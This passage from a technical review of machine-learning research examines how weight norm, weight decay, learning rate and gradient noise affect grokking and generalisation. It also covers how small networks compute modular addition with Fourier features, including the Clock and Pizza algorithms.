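| 46.4 | 0.85 | 1,492 | 587 |
| 54.6 | 1.00 | 4,077 | 1,256 |
| 62.8 | 1.15 | 13,426 | 8,007 |
| 71.0 | 1.30 | 27,925 | 16,893 |

At the lower learning rate, raising the norm by about half made grokking take 19 times as long. In a finer sweep, the delay grew exponentially for multiples from 0.85 to 1.25, roughly doubling with each increase of 0.1. At 1.30 the delay was about 70% of the exponential prediction, so the growth had begun to level off. Four values of p between 41 and 71 gave similar exponents for multiples from 0.85 to 1.15. The levelling off was stronger at p = 41, where the delay at 1.30 was 39% of the prediction.

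The one exception at the low end was p = 31, where networks with the norm held at 0.85 memorised the training pairs but did not grok within the time allowed. That norm may have been too small for the networks to represent the general solution well.

At a learning rate of 0.001, no network held at the highest norm, 1.30, grokked within 20,000 steps. If training had been limited to 20,000 steps, that norm would have seemed to prevent grokking entirely, and the group had earlier reported that a high norm does prevent it. In longer runs with 12 seeds each at p = 41 and p = 59, every network held at 1.30 grokked within 47,000 steps.

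Several checks support the view that the norm itself caused the delay. Rescaling the weights to their usual norm at every step left the grokking time about the same as in free training, so the rescaling did not cause the delay. Changing the norm once and then letting it vary freely also had little effect, because training soon brought it back. The effective learning rate can explain little of the delay. Holding the norm at 71 instead of 46 makes each step about a third smaller relative to the weights, but an eightfold change in the learning rate changed the grokking time by a factor of only 1.7 to 3.2.

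Holding the norm fixed also makes weight decay almost irrelevant, because decay shrinks all the weight matrices by the same factor and the rescaling undoes it. The norm therefore does not have to fall before this network generalises. This may be because cross-entropy training at a fixed norm can still lower the loss by changing the weights' direction to increase the normalised margin. Truong and colleagues have not derived the exponential law from theory.

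When they held the norm below its usual value, the speed-up matched that of stronger weight decay, so they do not count it as a separate effect. They argue that the slow states at norms of 63 to 71 are different because no weight-decay setting reaches them. Their own data do not support this claim. Their comparison included only λ of 1 and above, and elsewhere they report that networks trained freely at λ = 0.3 grok at a norm of about 63.

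### The effect of LayerNorm

The same researchers repeated the experiment on a one-layer attention model, with and without LayerNorm, which rescales each token's internal vector to a standard size. Without LayerNorm, grokking time rose about twice as steeply with the weight norm, on a logarithmic scale, as it had in the first network. The median time was 718 steps at 0.85 times the usual norm, 6,608 at 1.00 and 73,966 at 1.15. At 1.20, the growth was again slower than exponential.

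With LayerNorm, the total weight norm at grokking was no longer consistent across training fractions, but the norm of the final weight matrix, which turns the internal vector into scores, varied by only a few per cent. Holding that matrix's norm above its usual value at most doubled the time to grokking, and doing the same with an earlier group of weights had a similar effect.

This is expected if the norm matters because it sets the scale of the outputs. LayerNorm makes the size of the outputs mostly independent of the size of the earlier weights, so controlling the total norm no longer controls that scale. Most modern language models have normalisation layers, so the strong timing effect in the first network may not carry over to them.

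### Grokking without weight decay

Boursier and colleagues accept that classifiers can grok without weight decay, but say that, as far as they know, regression models cannot. They attribute this grokking to implicit regularisation, which can keep turning a classifier's weights towards a larger margin. In regression, unpenalised training stops when the loss reaches zero.

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues had already described an apparent counterexample in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2024). They trained a two-layer network on a polynomial regression problem with plain gradient descent and no regularisation, and its test performance improved late. They attribute the delay to a slow move from the lazy regime to the rich one. The disagreement depends on what counts as having fitted the training data. Nothing can change after the training loss reaches exactly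 zero, but a low but nonzero loss still has a gradient, which can keep changing the features.

Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, analyse a model where this is easy to see. The label y is 1 or −1. Each input has one informative coordinate, equal to εy for a small ε, and d coordinates of random noise, z. The model outputs

uv · εy + w · z

and learns u, v and w by gradient descent on the squared error. One of their experiments has 400 training examples, 360 noise coordinates, ε = 0.01 and no weight decay.

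Training fits the noise weights first. With 360 weights and 400 examples, they can account for about 90% of the variation in the training labels by chance. This gives the output the right sign on about 99.9% of the training examples, but test accuracy stays near 50% because the noise is unrelated to new labels. Although training accuracy is nearly perfect, the squared error is still about a tenth of its initial value, and this remaining error keeps training the informative coordinate.

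The contribution of that coordinate is θ = εuv. It grows slowly because its rate of change is proportional both to ε and to θ itself:

dθ/dt ≈ 2ε(1 − d/n)θ(1 − θ)

where n is the number of examples. As θ grows, the noise weights shrink in proportion to 1 − θ. A test accuracy of 95% requires θ to reach about 0.83. By Gning and Dohmatob's formula, this takes about 3,100 time units from θ = 0.01 and about 4,300 from θ = 0.001.

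The weight norm rises while this model learns to generalise. A faint feature needs large weights, so u² + v² has to reach about 200 to bring θ to 1, while the squared norm of the noise weights never exceeds about 9. Weight decay therefore works against the solution that generalises. In this example, λ = 0.0001 makes the model take about a quarter longer to generalise, and λ = 0.001 prevents generalisation completely.

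When there are more noise coordinates than examples, the noise weights can reduce the training loss to zero. No loss then remains to train the informative coordinate, and test accuracy stays at chance. The remark by Boursier and colleagues holds in that case, but not for regression models in general if researchers judge the fit by accuracy or low loss.

### Other penalties

Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, tested explicit penalties on norms other than L2. They trained a network with an L1 penalty on 40% of the pairs for addition modulo 97, and it grokked while its L2 norm was rising. A nuclear-norm penalty also produced grokking. With both penalties, generalisation took longer when the learning rate η or the penalty strength λ was smaller. They prove that, for a broad class of penalties, the penalty takes effect a number of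 steps proportional to 1/(ηλ) after the model has fitted the data. The delay in their experiments therefore scales as it does with weight decay, but the L2 norm does not track generalisation.

The L2 norm can also fall without leading to a good solution. In one example, the task was to recover a list of 100 numbers, only five of them non-zero, from 30 weighted sums. With a small L1 penalty, training first fitted the 30 sums and much later found the right list. With a small L2 penalty and large starting values, the error on the true list also dropped suddenly as the norm fell, but it levelled off well above zero. More training would not have helped, because the list that fits the sums with the smallest L2 norm is not sparse.

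Notsawo and colleagues then wrote each number as a product of two or more factors. Gradient descent recovered the sparse list without a penalty when it started from small values. With large starting values, a small L2 penalty on the factors produced genuine grokking. This is expected, because penalising the factors this way favours zeros in their products.

### Does the norm cause generalisation?

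A falling norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for a network to generalise. The networks whose norm was held constant still generalised, and the model with the faint feature generalised while its norm rose. In Truong and colleagues' sweep paper, 15 networks trained on sparse parity, where the answer depends on three bits of a longer string, learned the general rule no later than they fitted the training data. Their squared norm was between 64% and 97% higher at the end of training than when they had fitted the data, even with λ = 1. Conversely, most of the λ = 2 networks failed to generalise despite their low norms, and a falling norm did not recover the sparse list.

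The norm has a causal effect on timing, at least for modular addition in small networks without normalisation layers, but other things affect timing too. In *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026), the researchers mixed the network's internal representations during training to stop them from concentrating in a few directions. This delayed grokking by about 5,000 steps. When they also rescaled the weights to follow the norm of an untouched run, the delay was about 8,300 steps, and 28 of 30 runs grokked. Networks with matching norms can therefore generalise at very different times.

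Truong and colleagues take this as evidence that the concentration of the representations, rather than the norm, is the main cause of grokking. The experiment does not establish this, because mixing representations could also slow learning by disrupting the network's calculations. They also found that representations in fully connected networks could concentrate without any grokking.

The evidence on timing comes mostly from papers with overlapping authors and from very small models. It supports using the weight norm to help explain when a particular network generalises on modular addition. Whether the slow phase leads to a good solution depends on whether the penalty favours a solution that suits the task.

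## Which algorithm a network learns for modular addition

The grokking experiments show when a network learns modular addition, but not how it computes the sum. Two networks can give the same answer for every input and still compute it differently. Modular addition is a good task for studying this because there are only p² possible inputs for modulus p, and researchers have worked out in detail how small networks compute the answers.

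The inputs are two numbers a and b, each from 0 to p − 1. Each is usually encoded as a one-hot list of p digits, with a 1 in the number's position and 0s elsewhere. The network outputs a score for every possible answer c and predicts the c with the highest score.

### A table or a circle

One solution, described by Morwani and colleagues, is to memorise the answer for every pair (a, b) using 2p² units that square their input. Each pair has two units. The first outputs 4 when both inputs match the pair, 1 when only one does, and 0 when neither does. The second outputs 1 when only one input matches and 0 otherwise. Subtracting the second from the first gives a nonzero result only for that pair. The network is a lookup table, so it would work equally well if the answers were random.

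Trained networks usually do something else. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues took apart a small transformer and found that it turned numbers into angles. The number a becomes the angle 2πka/p on a circle, where k is a whole number called the frequency. Adding the numbers then means adding the angles, and passing p brings the angle back to where it began. The answer is the c for which this cosine is largest:

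cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

For example, 5 + 4 = 2 modulo 7. The table gives the cosine for each possible answer. Frequencies k and p − k give the same cosines, so only three frequencies are distinct for p = 7.

| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
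| k = 3 | 0.62 | −0.90 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Sum | −0.5 | −0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Any one frequency gives the right answer, but its lead over the nearest wrong answer is only 0.38. Summing the frequencies gives a lead of 3.5, or 1.17 per frequency. Combining frequencies helps even more when p is large. At p = 113, a single frequency has a lead of 0.0015, while all 56 together have a lead of about 1.01 per frequency.

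The network has to produce the cosine of a sum from separate functions of a and b. Squaring does this:

(cos A + cos B)² = 1 + ½cos 2A + ½cos 2B + cos(A + B) + cos(A − B)

A = 2πka/p + φ₁ and B = 2πkb/p + φ₂, where the phases φ₁ and φ₂ shift the waves sideways. If the output weights also form a wave, with phase φ₁ + φ₂, the term cos(A + B) contributes exactly the required cosine. The unwanted terms still depend on the phases, so they cancel when the network adds up units with different phases. Gromov (2023) gave explicit weights of this kind in *Grokking modular arithmetic*. Splitting a list of numbers into waves is called a Fourier transform, so researchers call such weights Fourier features. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) reports them for sums of three and five numbers as well.

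### The maximum-margin argument

The lookup table and the Fourier network both answer every pair correctly, so Morwani and colleagues use the margin, rather than accuracy, to explain why training produces the Fourier network. Their theorem covers networks with one hidden layer of at least 4(p − 1) units with squared activations, trained on all p² pairs for a prime p. In every maximum-margin network of this kind, each unit's weights contain a single frequency, with matching phases, and every frequency appears in at least one unit.

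They measure the size of the weights with the L2,3 norm, which is the cube root of the sum of the cubes of the units' Euclidean norms. The largest possible normalised margin is then

√(2/27) / (√p (p − 1))

At p = 71 this is 0.00046. The lookup table reaches only about 0.00008, even with its weights balanced to minimise the norm. The margin theorem of Wei and colleagues, which also holds for this norm, implies that a very small penalty favours the Fourier solution.

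The proof treats maximising the margin as a game between two players. One picks the weights, within a fixed norm, to maximise the average gap between the scores of the right answer and the best wrong one. The other tries to minimise that average by choosing a distribution over the training pairs, which sets how much each one counts. If each player's choice is the best reply to the other's, the weights have the maximum margin, so Morwani and colleagues look for weights and a distribution that meet this condition.

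By symmetry, they guess that the opponent counts all pairs equally. To find the best weights against this, they first replace the best wrong answer with the average wrong answer, which lets them treat each unit separately. A unit with input weights u and v and output weights w contributes

2/((p − 1)p²) × Σ û(j) v̂(j) ŵ(−j)

where the sum runs over all non-zero frequencies j and û(j) measures how much of frequency j there is in u. Each term is a product of three amounts, while the norm limits the sum of their squares. Dividing a unit equally between two frequencies multiplies each amount by 0.71, so each product falls to 0.35 of its former value and the two together come to 0.71. A unit therefore contributes most when it uses one frequency.

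They then combine 4(p − 1) such units into a network in which every pair has the same gap and all the wrong answers tie. Since the gaps are equal, the opponent gains nothing by counting some pairs more than others. Using the average of the wrong answers instead of the best one made no difference, because they all tie. The proof also shows that the wrong answers must tie in any other maximum-margin network, which requires the network to use every frequency, as in the bottom row of the table for p = 7.

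The proof does not work with an ordinary L2 penalty. A squared unit's output grows with the cube of its weights, so splitting it into two units that each produce half the output leaves the total L2,3 norm unchanged. For these units, however, the split raises the squared Euclidean norm by 26%, so an L2 penalty discourages it. A ReLU unit's output grows with the square of its weights, so splitting one does not change that norm. Morwani and colleagues trained a ReLU network with an L2 penalty at p = 71, and its units were spread almost evenly over the frequencies, though a typical unit had only about 90% of its input power in one frequency.

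The choice of norm is also an assumption about the optimiser. *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) analyses the same task with a tiny penalty on the largest weight instead, to imitate Adam.

The theorem assumes training on every pair, so it does not apply to generalisation to held-out pairs. It also describes global optima, which training may not reach. In the experiments with squared units, gradient descent did approach the predicted margin, but the learning rate had to rise from 0.05 to 51.2 for it to do so in 40,000 steps.

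### Every frequency, or only a few

Many trained networks use far fewer frequencies than the theorem predicts. *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit* (2026) analyses a publicly released one-layer transformer through five key frequencies, out of a possible 56. Its developers trained it on 30% of the pairs for p = 113, with a weight decay of 1. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports six to eight significant frequencies in recurrent networks, which read their inputs one at a time. These results do not contradict the theorem, which assumes a different architecture and different training data, but they show that its prediction does not always hold in other settings.

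The number of frequencies can also change after a network has learned the task. Schiffman (2026, *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*) trained three two-layer transformers at p = 53. They grokked at around epoch 800, using a few frequencies that differed from run to run. When weight decay was left on until epoch 20,000, the number of frequencies rose towards the maximum of 26. When Schiffman switched it off after grokking, the number stayed small. This is direct evidence that weight decay can change a network's internal method after it has learned the task.

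Schiffman's explanation is that spreading the computation over more rotations lowers the norm. If a rotation's contribution is proportional to its weights, one rotation that contributes 1 has a squared norm of 1, while two that contribute ½ each have a combined squared norm of ½. But proportionality is an assumption. If the contribution grows with the cube of the weights, as it does for squared units, the two smaller rotations total 1.26, and spreading raises the norm. Using more frequencies still increases the correct answer's margin over the wrong ones, so the best number of frequencies depends on the architecture as well as the penalty. This may be why the released transformer still had only five key frequencies at epoch 40,000 despite its strong weight decay, though the two papers also count frequencies differently.

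### Fourier features without a penalty

A network can learn Fourier features without regularisation. Gromov trained a network with quadratic activations on about half of the input pairs, using plain gradient descent on the squared error and no regularisation. The network generalised, and its weights became waves whose phases approximately matched. Adding regularisation or using an adaptive optimiser reduced the training steps and data it needed.

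Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, explain how they can arise from very small starting weights. Their network also uses squared units and squared error, but it trains on all the pairs. At first, every unit's output is close to zero, so the units barely affect one another. Each unit's weights turn towards the pattern that best matches the remaining error, while their norm grows slowly and then very quickly. Once a group of units with the same frequency has grown large, it removes that frequency from the error and the loss drops. The units that are still small then turn towards the error that remains.

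The order in which the network learns frequencies depends on how strongly each one appears in the encoding of the numbers. In one experiment with p = 20, the encoding had three waves, with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. The network learned them in that order, and the theory predicts that the loss falls to 24%, then 5%, then 0% of its initial value. One-hot encoding contains every frequency equally, so it sets no order. Kunin and colleagues prove that their account matches gradient descent with tiny steps in a simpler linear model, but for modular addition they rely partly on simulations and assume that the units of a group become active together.

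With one-hot inputs, each small unit increases a quantity that equals, up to a constant, the sum of triple products in the margin proof, which is why both accounts predict one frequency per unit. Finding single-frequency units in a trained network is therefore not evidence that a penalty produced them. If the network was trained with squared error, finding every frequency is not evidence of a penalty either, because the loss on the full set of pairs reaches zero only when the network has learned all the frequencies.

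With one-hot inputs, the starting weights determine which frequency a unit learns. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, show that the frequencies inside a unit compete, and that the winner usually starts with large amplitudes and well-matched phases. A simplified equation shows why a small advantage is enough. If the phases match and a frequency has the same amplitude x in all three sets of weights, then early in training

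dx/dt = Cx² − λx

where C is a positive constant and λ is the weight decay. Without decay, a frequency that starts at 0.11 reaches 10 when one that started at 0.10 has only reached 0.99, so a 10% head start has become a tenfold lead. With decay, a frequency grows only if it starts above λ/C.

This threshold comes from Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), who also explain in *Probability-Signature Dynamics* why waves appear. Increasing a by 1 shifts the answer by 1, and waves are the patterns that keep their shape under such a shift. They tested different decay strengths with 10% of the training labels randomised. Without decay, the network memorised all the labels and got 0% of held-out pairs right. At λ = 0.0001 it got nearly everything right, including the random labels, and at 0.0005 it generalised without fitting the random labels. At 0.001 it failed to converge. A tendency towards waves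 early in training is therefore not always enough to produce a network that generalises.

He et al. reach a similar conclusion about weight decay. When they trained on 75% of the pairs with strong decay, each unit of the memorising network already had a dominant frequency mixed with weaker ones. They attribute the later improvement on held-out pairs to decay removing the weaker frequencies.

Individual units can also fail to settle on one frequency. Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, studied a single ReLU unit trained without weight decay. With positive probability, random initialisation produces starting weights from which the unit comes to respond to only one input pair, and then to none. Its weights then stop changing while still spread over more than one frequency. If the starting weights are perfectly symmetric, the final weights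 are spread equally over all the frequencies. One unit cannot solve the task, so this does not rule out a Fourier solution for a whole network.

### Clock and Pizza

Two networks can both use circles and still combine the angles differently. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, compared two one-layer transformers at p = 59, one with normal attention and one with attention fixed at a constant value. Normal attention lets a network multiply signals from the two inputs. That network added the angles directly, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock algorithm. The other averaged the two points on the circle and used the direction of the midpoint, which they call the Pizza algorithm. The scores for answer c are:

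Clock: cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

Pizza: |cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The extra factor makes Pizza less reliable for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock with k = 1, both 3 + 4 and 1 + 6 equal 7. The Clock score for the right answer is 1 in both cases, but the Pizza score is 0.97 for 3 + 4 and 0.26 for 1 + 6. For 1 + 7, the midpoint is the centre of the circle, which has no direction, so the Pizza score is 0 for every answer.

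Using several frequencies compensates for this, since numbers opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the constant-attention network, its accuracy was 32.8%, compared with 91.4% with three circles. The normal-attention network reached 100% with three. With one circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the constant-attention network's scores, and the Clock formula explained 75%.

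They also trained networks between these two extremes and found sharp transitions between the algorithms as they varied the width and the strength of attention. Some networks ran several imperfect copies of Pizza in parallel, and others did not use circles at all. The task and training data were the same throughout, so neither can explain which algorithm a network learned.

The two algorithms are more similar at the level of individual units. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), example units from Clock, Pizza and simpler networks look like the same wave once their frequencies are rescaled to 1. One unit's weights may therefore not be enough to tell which algorithm the whole network uses.

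Even a small architectural choice, such as whether a and b share input weights, can affect the scores. He et al. use shared weights and prove that squared units then give false peaks at 2a and 2b, half as high as the peak at the right answer. In the network that Morwani et al. construct, a and b have separate weights and these peaks cancel.

### Features that change while the loss is flat

A network may not have settled on a method when its training loss becomes low and steady. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) trained 20 ReLU networks at p = 31 and examined updates 4,500 to 12,000, a window they had fixed in advance. Throughout the window, every network classified all its training pairs correctly and its training loss varied by less than 8%. Held-out accuracy nevertheless rose from zero to above 90%.

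The hidden features improved before the output layer did. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan repeatedly fitted a new output layer to these features, using only the training pairs and leaving the network unchanged. The new layer reached 90% held-out accuracy more than 3,000 updates before the network's own output layer did. Over the window, the share of hidden activity that depends only on a + b rose from about 0.02 to 0.12. That share would be 0.4 in the maximum-margin network of squared units, whose hidden activity also includes the unwanted terms. A network can therefore reach good held-out accuracy well before it has the clean structure that the margin theorem describes, although the comparison is rough because this network used ReLU units.

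The features could keep changing partly because the optimiser took steps of a fixed length, however small the gradient was, so a flat loss did not stop the weights from moving. The experiments also used weight decay, and they do not show how much each contributed.

### What each account predicts

| Part of the algorithm | Maximum margin | Growth from small weights | Trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
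| Frequencies in each unit | One | One | Often one, or nearly one |
| Phases | Match | Come to match | Match approximately |
| Which frequencies | All | Depends on the encoding and the starting weights | Can differ between runs |
| How many | All | All, under squared error on every pair | From about five to all |
| Clock or Pizza | No prediction | No prediction | Depends on attention and width |
| When the features form | No prediction | Order and approximate times | Sometimes after the training loss has levelled off |

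The evidence that weight decay has a separate effect is strongest for the number of frequencies, because that number stopped rising when Schiffman switched the decay off. None of these accounts can yet predict how many frequencies a particular transformer will use when trained on only some of the pairs.

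## Learning rate and gradient noise: same weight norm, different solution

Much of the theory so far assumes infinitely small steps and no gradient noise. In linear regression, step size and noise do not affect which interpolating solution training reaches, but they can in networks with more than one layer.

### Where large steps can settle

Suppose the loss along some direction is (h/2)x², where h is the curvature and x the distance from the minimum. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − ηh, so the distance shrinks if h is below 2/η and grows if h is above it. Gradient descent can therefore settle at a minimum only if the largest curvature there, known as the sharpness, is no more than about 2/η.

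This can decide between solutions. An earlier example was the model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ with w₁ = u₁v₁ and w₂ = u₂v₂, trained on the input (2, 1) with target 2. With the loss ½(output − 2)², the sharpness at any zero-loss setting is

4(u₁² + v₁²) + (u₂² + v₂²)

This is also the squared length of the output's gradient with respect to the weights. Averaged over the training examples, that squared length is ‖J‖², the squared Jacobian norm, which measures how much small changes in the weights change the outputs. A very small L2 penalty selects (w₁, w₂) = (1, 0), where the sharpness is at least 8, whereas at (0, 2) the sharpness can be as low as 4. With a learning rate between 0.25 and 0.5, gradient descent can settle at (0, 2) but not at (1, 0), even though (1, 0) needs only half the squared weight norm. On the new input (0, 1), the solution (0, 2) outputs 2 and (1, 0) outputs 0.

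Training does not always diverge when the steps are too large for it to settle at a minimum. Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues (*SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features*, 2022) proved that SGD on a model with a single weight w and output w²x can bounce between the two sides of a valley forever. For example, if every input and target is 1 and the loss is ¼(w² − 1)², the sharpness at w = 1 is 2, so the learning rate limit for settling there is 1. At η = 1.1, w eventually alternates between 0.81 and 1.12, and the loss never falls below 0.015.

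### What noise does near zero loss

Andriushchenko and colleagues also show that, with squared error, an SGD step on one example is identical to a full-batch step with random errors added to the labels. The variance of these errors is proportional to the training loss. At an interpolating solution the noise is therefore zero and training stops, so noise can continue to affect which solution training reaches only if something keeps the loss above zero.

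Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, kept it there by adding fresh noise to the labels at every step. A product uv trained on the input 1 shows the effect. If e is the error on the noisy label, a step changes u to u − ηev and v to v − ηeu. Multiplying out gives

new (u² − v²) = (1 − η²e²) × old (u² − v²)

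Without noise, e goes to zero and the difference stops changing. With noise, the difference keeps shrinking until u and v are equal in size, which minimises ‖J‖² = u² + v² for a given product. The difference shrinks slowly, halving about every 6,900 steps when η = 0.1 and errors are about 0.1.

Blanc and colleagues prove a general version for smooth networks with squared error. Under label noise, a zero-error setting attracts training if and only if it is a local minimum of ‖J‖² among zero-error settings. In one experiment, they trained a model to recover a 100 × 100 matrix of rank 5 from 2,500 measurements. Training fitted the measurements with or without noise, but the test error later fell to zero only with noise.

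That experiment cannot separate the Jacobian norm from the weight norm, because in this problem ‖J‖² is on average proportional to the squared weight norm. The two-input model can separate them, since label noise leads it towards (0, 2) and a small L2 penalty leads it towards (1, 0).

### Same penalised loss, different test error

D'Angelo and colleagues tested whether ordinary SGD has a similar preference when weight decay, instead of label noise, keeps the loss up. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and on Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. They used SGD without momentum or data augmentation, so weight decay was equivalent to an L2 penalty. Each run used a small or large learning rate, with or without weight decay. After 250 epochs (passes through the training data), they lowered the learning rate to 0.001 in every run.

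Three of the runs ended with the same cross-entropy and weight norm, and therefore the same penalised loss, but their test errors differed. Only runs with a large initial learning rate reached the best test error. The penalised loss therefore cannot explain why some of these networks generalise better than others.

D'Angelo and colleagues go further and call the norm of the learned weights inconsequential. This comparison does not support such a strong conclusion, because ResNet-18 has batch normalisation, so much of its weight norm has no effect on the function it computes.

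They also report a grid of CIFAR-10 runs. The table gives some of the test errors, in per cent, for a running average of the weights. Averaging removes most of the noise.

| Weight decay λ | η = 0.001 | η = 0.01 | η = 0.05 | η = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33 | 25 | 17 | 13 |
| 0.001 | 33 | 21 | 13 | 11 |
| 0.005 | 34 | 16 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 34 | 11 | 10 | 13 |

Without decay, a higher learning rate cut the error from 33% to 13%. Decay did not help at the lowest learning rate, but at η = 0.01 it cut the error from 25% to 11%.

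The failure at η = 0.001 may be partly due to short training. Even with λ = 0.01, weight decay needs about 100,000 steps to shrink the weights substantially, and these runs lasted about 39,000 steps (100 epochs with batches of 128 images).

### The proposed mechanism

D'Angelo and colleagues attribute the benefit of weight decay to sustained gradient noise. Without decay, a classifier's weights keep growing after it has fitted the training data, and the gradient noise vanishes along with the loss. Decay stops the growth, and with a large learning rate the loss then levels off above zero and the noise persists.

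The weight norm can greatly affect gradient noise. With two classes, an example whose correct class has a logit g higher than the other class's contributes noise in proportion to 1/(1 + e^g). In a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, doubling the weights quadruples g. An increase from 2 to 8, for example, reduces this factor from 0.12 to 0.0003.

They conjecture that SGD then fluctuates around a network whose weights are a stationary point of

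L(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖² + ησ²‖J(w)‖²

where σ is the scale of the noise, which itself depends on η and λ. They have not proved this. The argument treats the noise as Gaussian and assumes that the loss is about equally sensitive to every example's output.

The measurements are mostly consistent with the conjecture. As the product ηλ increased, the training loss and the noise scale rose, and the Jacobian norm of the averaged network fell. Runs with the same product had similar test errors and Jacobian norms. Test error was lowest at an intermediate product, so a smaller Jacobian norm did not always come with lower test error. The training loss also levelled off in VGG, an older image classifier, trained without batch normalisation, so the mechanism does not seem to depend on scale-invariant weights.

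They report that the best product on Tiny-ImageNet is about 0.005 and that larger values regularise too much. But 0.005 is also the largest product that their listed settings allow, so it is unclear how they located this optimum. On CIFAR-10, every test error of 9% or less came from a product between about 0.0002 and 0.001.

The product also cannot be the whole explanation, because it is zero for every run without decay, yet the errors of those runs range from 13% to 33%.

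One measurement went against the conjecture. When the researchers lowered the learning rate at the end of training instead of averaging the weights, the networks that had started with larger learning rates ended with larger Jacobian norms. They suggest that lowering the learning rate and removing the decay changed the noise, which in turn changed the solution. But the runs with equal penalised losses also ended with a lower learning rate, so the Jacobian norm may not explain why their test errors differed.

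In a further experiment, D'Angelo and colleagues removed differences in weight norm by making a ResNet-18 fully scale-invariant and rescaling its weights to norm 1 after every step. They started training at learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.005 and finished every run at 0.0001. The final test error still depended on the initial learning rate and was lowest at an intermediate value. This is direct evidence that the learning rate can change the solution at a fixed weight norm, although it does not show that the Jacobian norm is the reason.

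Networks can differ even when their test accuracy is the same. In *How Does the Optimizer Implicitly Bias the Model Merging Loss Landscape?*, Zhang, Theus and colleagues (2025) trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 and averaged the weights of pairs of networks. Networks trained at learning rates of η = 0.01 and η = 0.2 both reached about 75% accuracy. Averaging a pair raised accuracy by a median of 0.2 percentage points at the lower rate and 1.2 at the higher one. Across learning rates and batch sizes, the gain followed a single measure of noise, η/(B(1 − μ)), where B is the batch size and μ the momentum, and it was largest at intermediate noise.

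### When in training decay matters

If weight decay works by maintaining gradient noise, it should matter most while the learning rate is large. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks*, trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and switched weight decay on or off partway through. Applying decay throughout gave a test error of about 5%. Starting it at epoch 50 gave about 7%, and starting later brought no benefit. Stopping it at epoch 100 still gave about 5%. Bjorck and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that even stopping at epoch 50 did little harm.

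The penalised loss does not easily explain these results. A network whose weight decay starts late finishes training on the penalised loss, while one whose decay stops early finishes on the unpenalised loss. Yet the network with early decay is better.

Golatkar and colleagues also applied weight decay during a single 50-epoch window. Compared with no decay, accuracy rose by 1.92 points when the window began at the start of training, 1.39 when it began at epoch 25 and 0.24 when it began at epoch 50. The latest window left smaller weights at the end of training than the earliest one, so a small final norm does not explain the gains.

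However, the experiment confounds the timing of decay with its strength. Each step of decay shrinks the weights by ηλ, and the learning rate fell by 3% per epoch, so about 78% of all the shrinkage took place in the first 50 epochs and 95% in the first 100. A second schedule, which cut the learning rate tenfold every 60 epochs, has the same problem. Runs at a constant learning rate were inconclusive because they did not train well.

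Arefin, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues avoided this confound in *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining* (2026). They trained language models with Muon and applied weight decay for a tenth of training, either early or late, while the learning rate was constant, so the decay shrank the weights by the same factor in both cases. In models with 162 million, 405 million and 1.4 billion weights, decay at the start lowered the final loss, and decay beginning 60% of the way through raised it.

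The benefit of early weight decay can take a long time to appear. In one run with 1.4 billion weights, decay was applied for the first 44% of training. When it stopped, the cross-entropy loss was 0.26 nats higher than without decay, but by the end of training it was 0.028 nats lower. Early decay did not help AdamW at 405 million weights, so timing does not have this effect with every optimiser.

Two experiments suggest that early decay works by changing the size of the steps relative to the weights. Arefin and colleagues recorded these step sizes in runs with and without early decay, then replayed them in networks with fixed weight norms. The early-decay sequence lowered the loss by about 0.022 nats, compared with 0.017 in the original runs. Bjorck and colleagues trained image classifiers without decay but rescaled the weights after each epoch to match the norms of decayed networks. This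 roughly reproduced the results of early, late and constant decay.

Weight decay can help more in the middle of training than at the start. Ali (2026), in *Critical Windows of Complexity Control*, trained small transformers to apply two operations in a row and tested them on pairs of operations that they had not seen together. Accuracy was 0.91 with constant decay throughout training and up to 0.93 with decay only for a quarter of training in the middle. With decay only in the first quarter, it was 0.15, about the same as with no decay. But the temporary decay was four times as strong as the constant decay, and in other runs constant decay of nearly that strength also ruined accuracy. Early decay may therefore have failed because it was too strong for that stage.

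### Whether weight decay stabilises training

Practitioners often credit weight decay with stabilising training. Saether, Kolic and colleagues tested this in *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?* (2026), using full-batch gradient descent to train small networks on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. Training of this kind typically reaches what researchers call the edge of stability, where the sharpness has risen to about 2/η and hovers there while the loss rises on some steps and falls on others.

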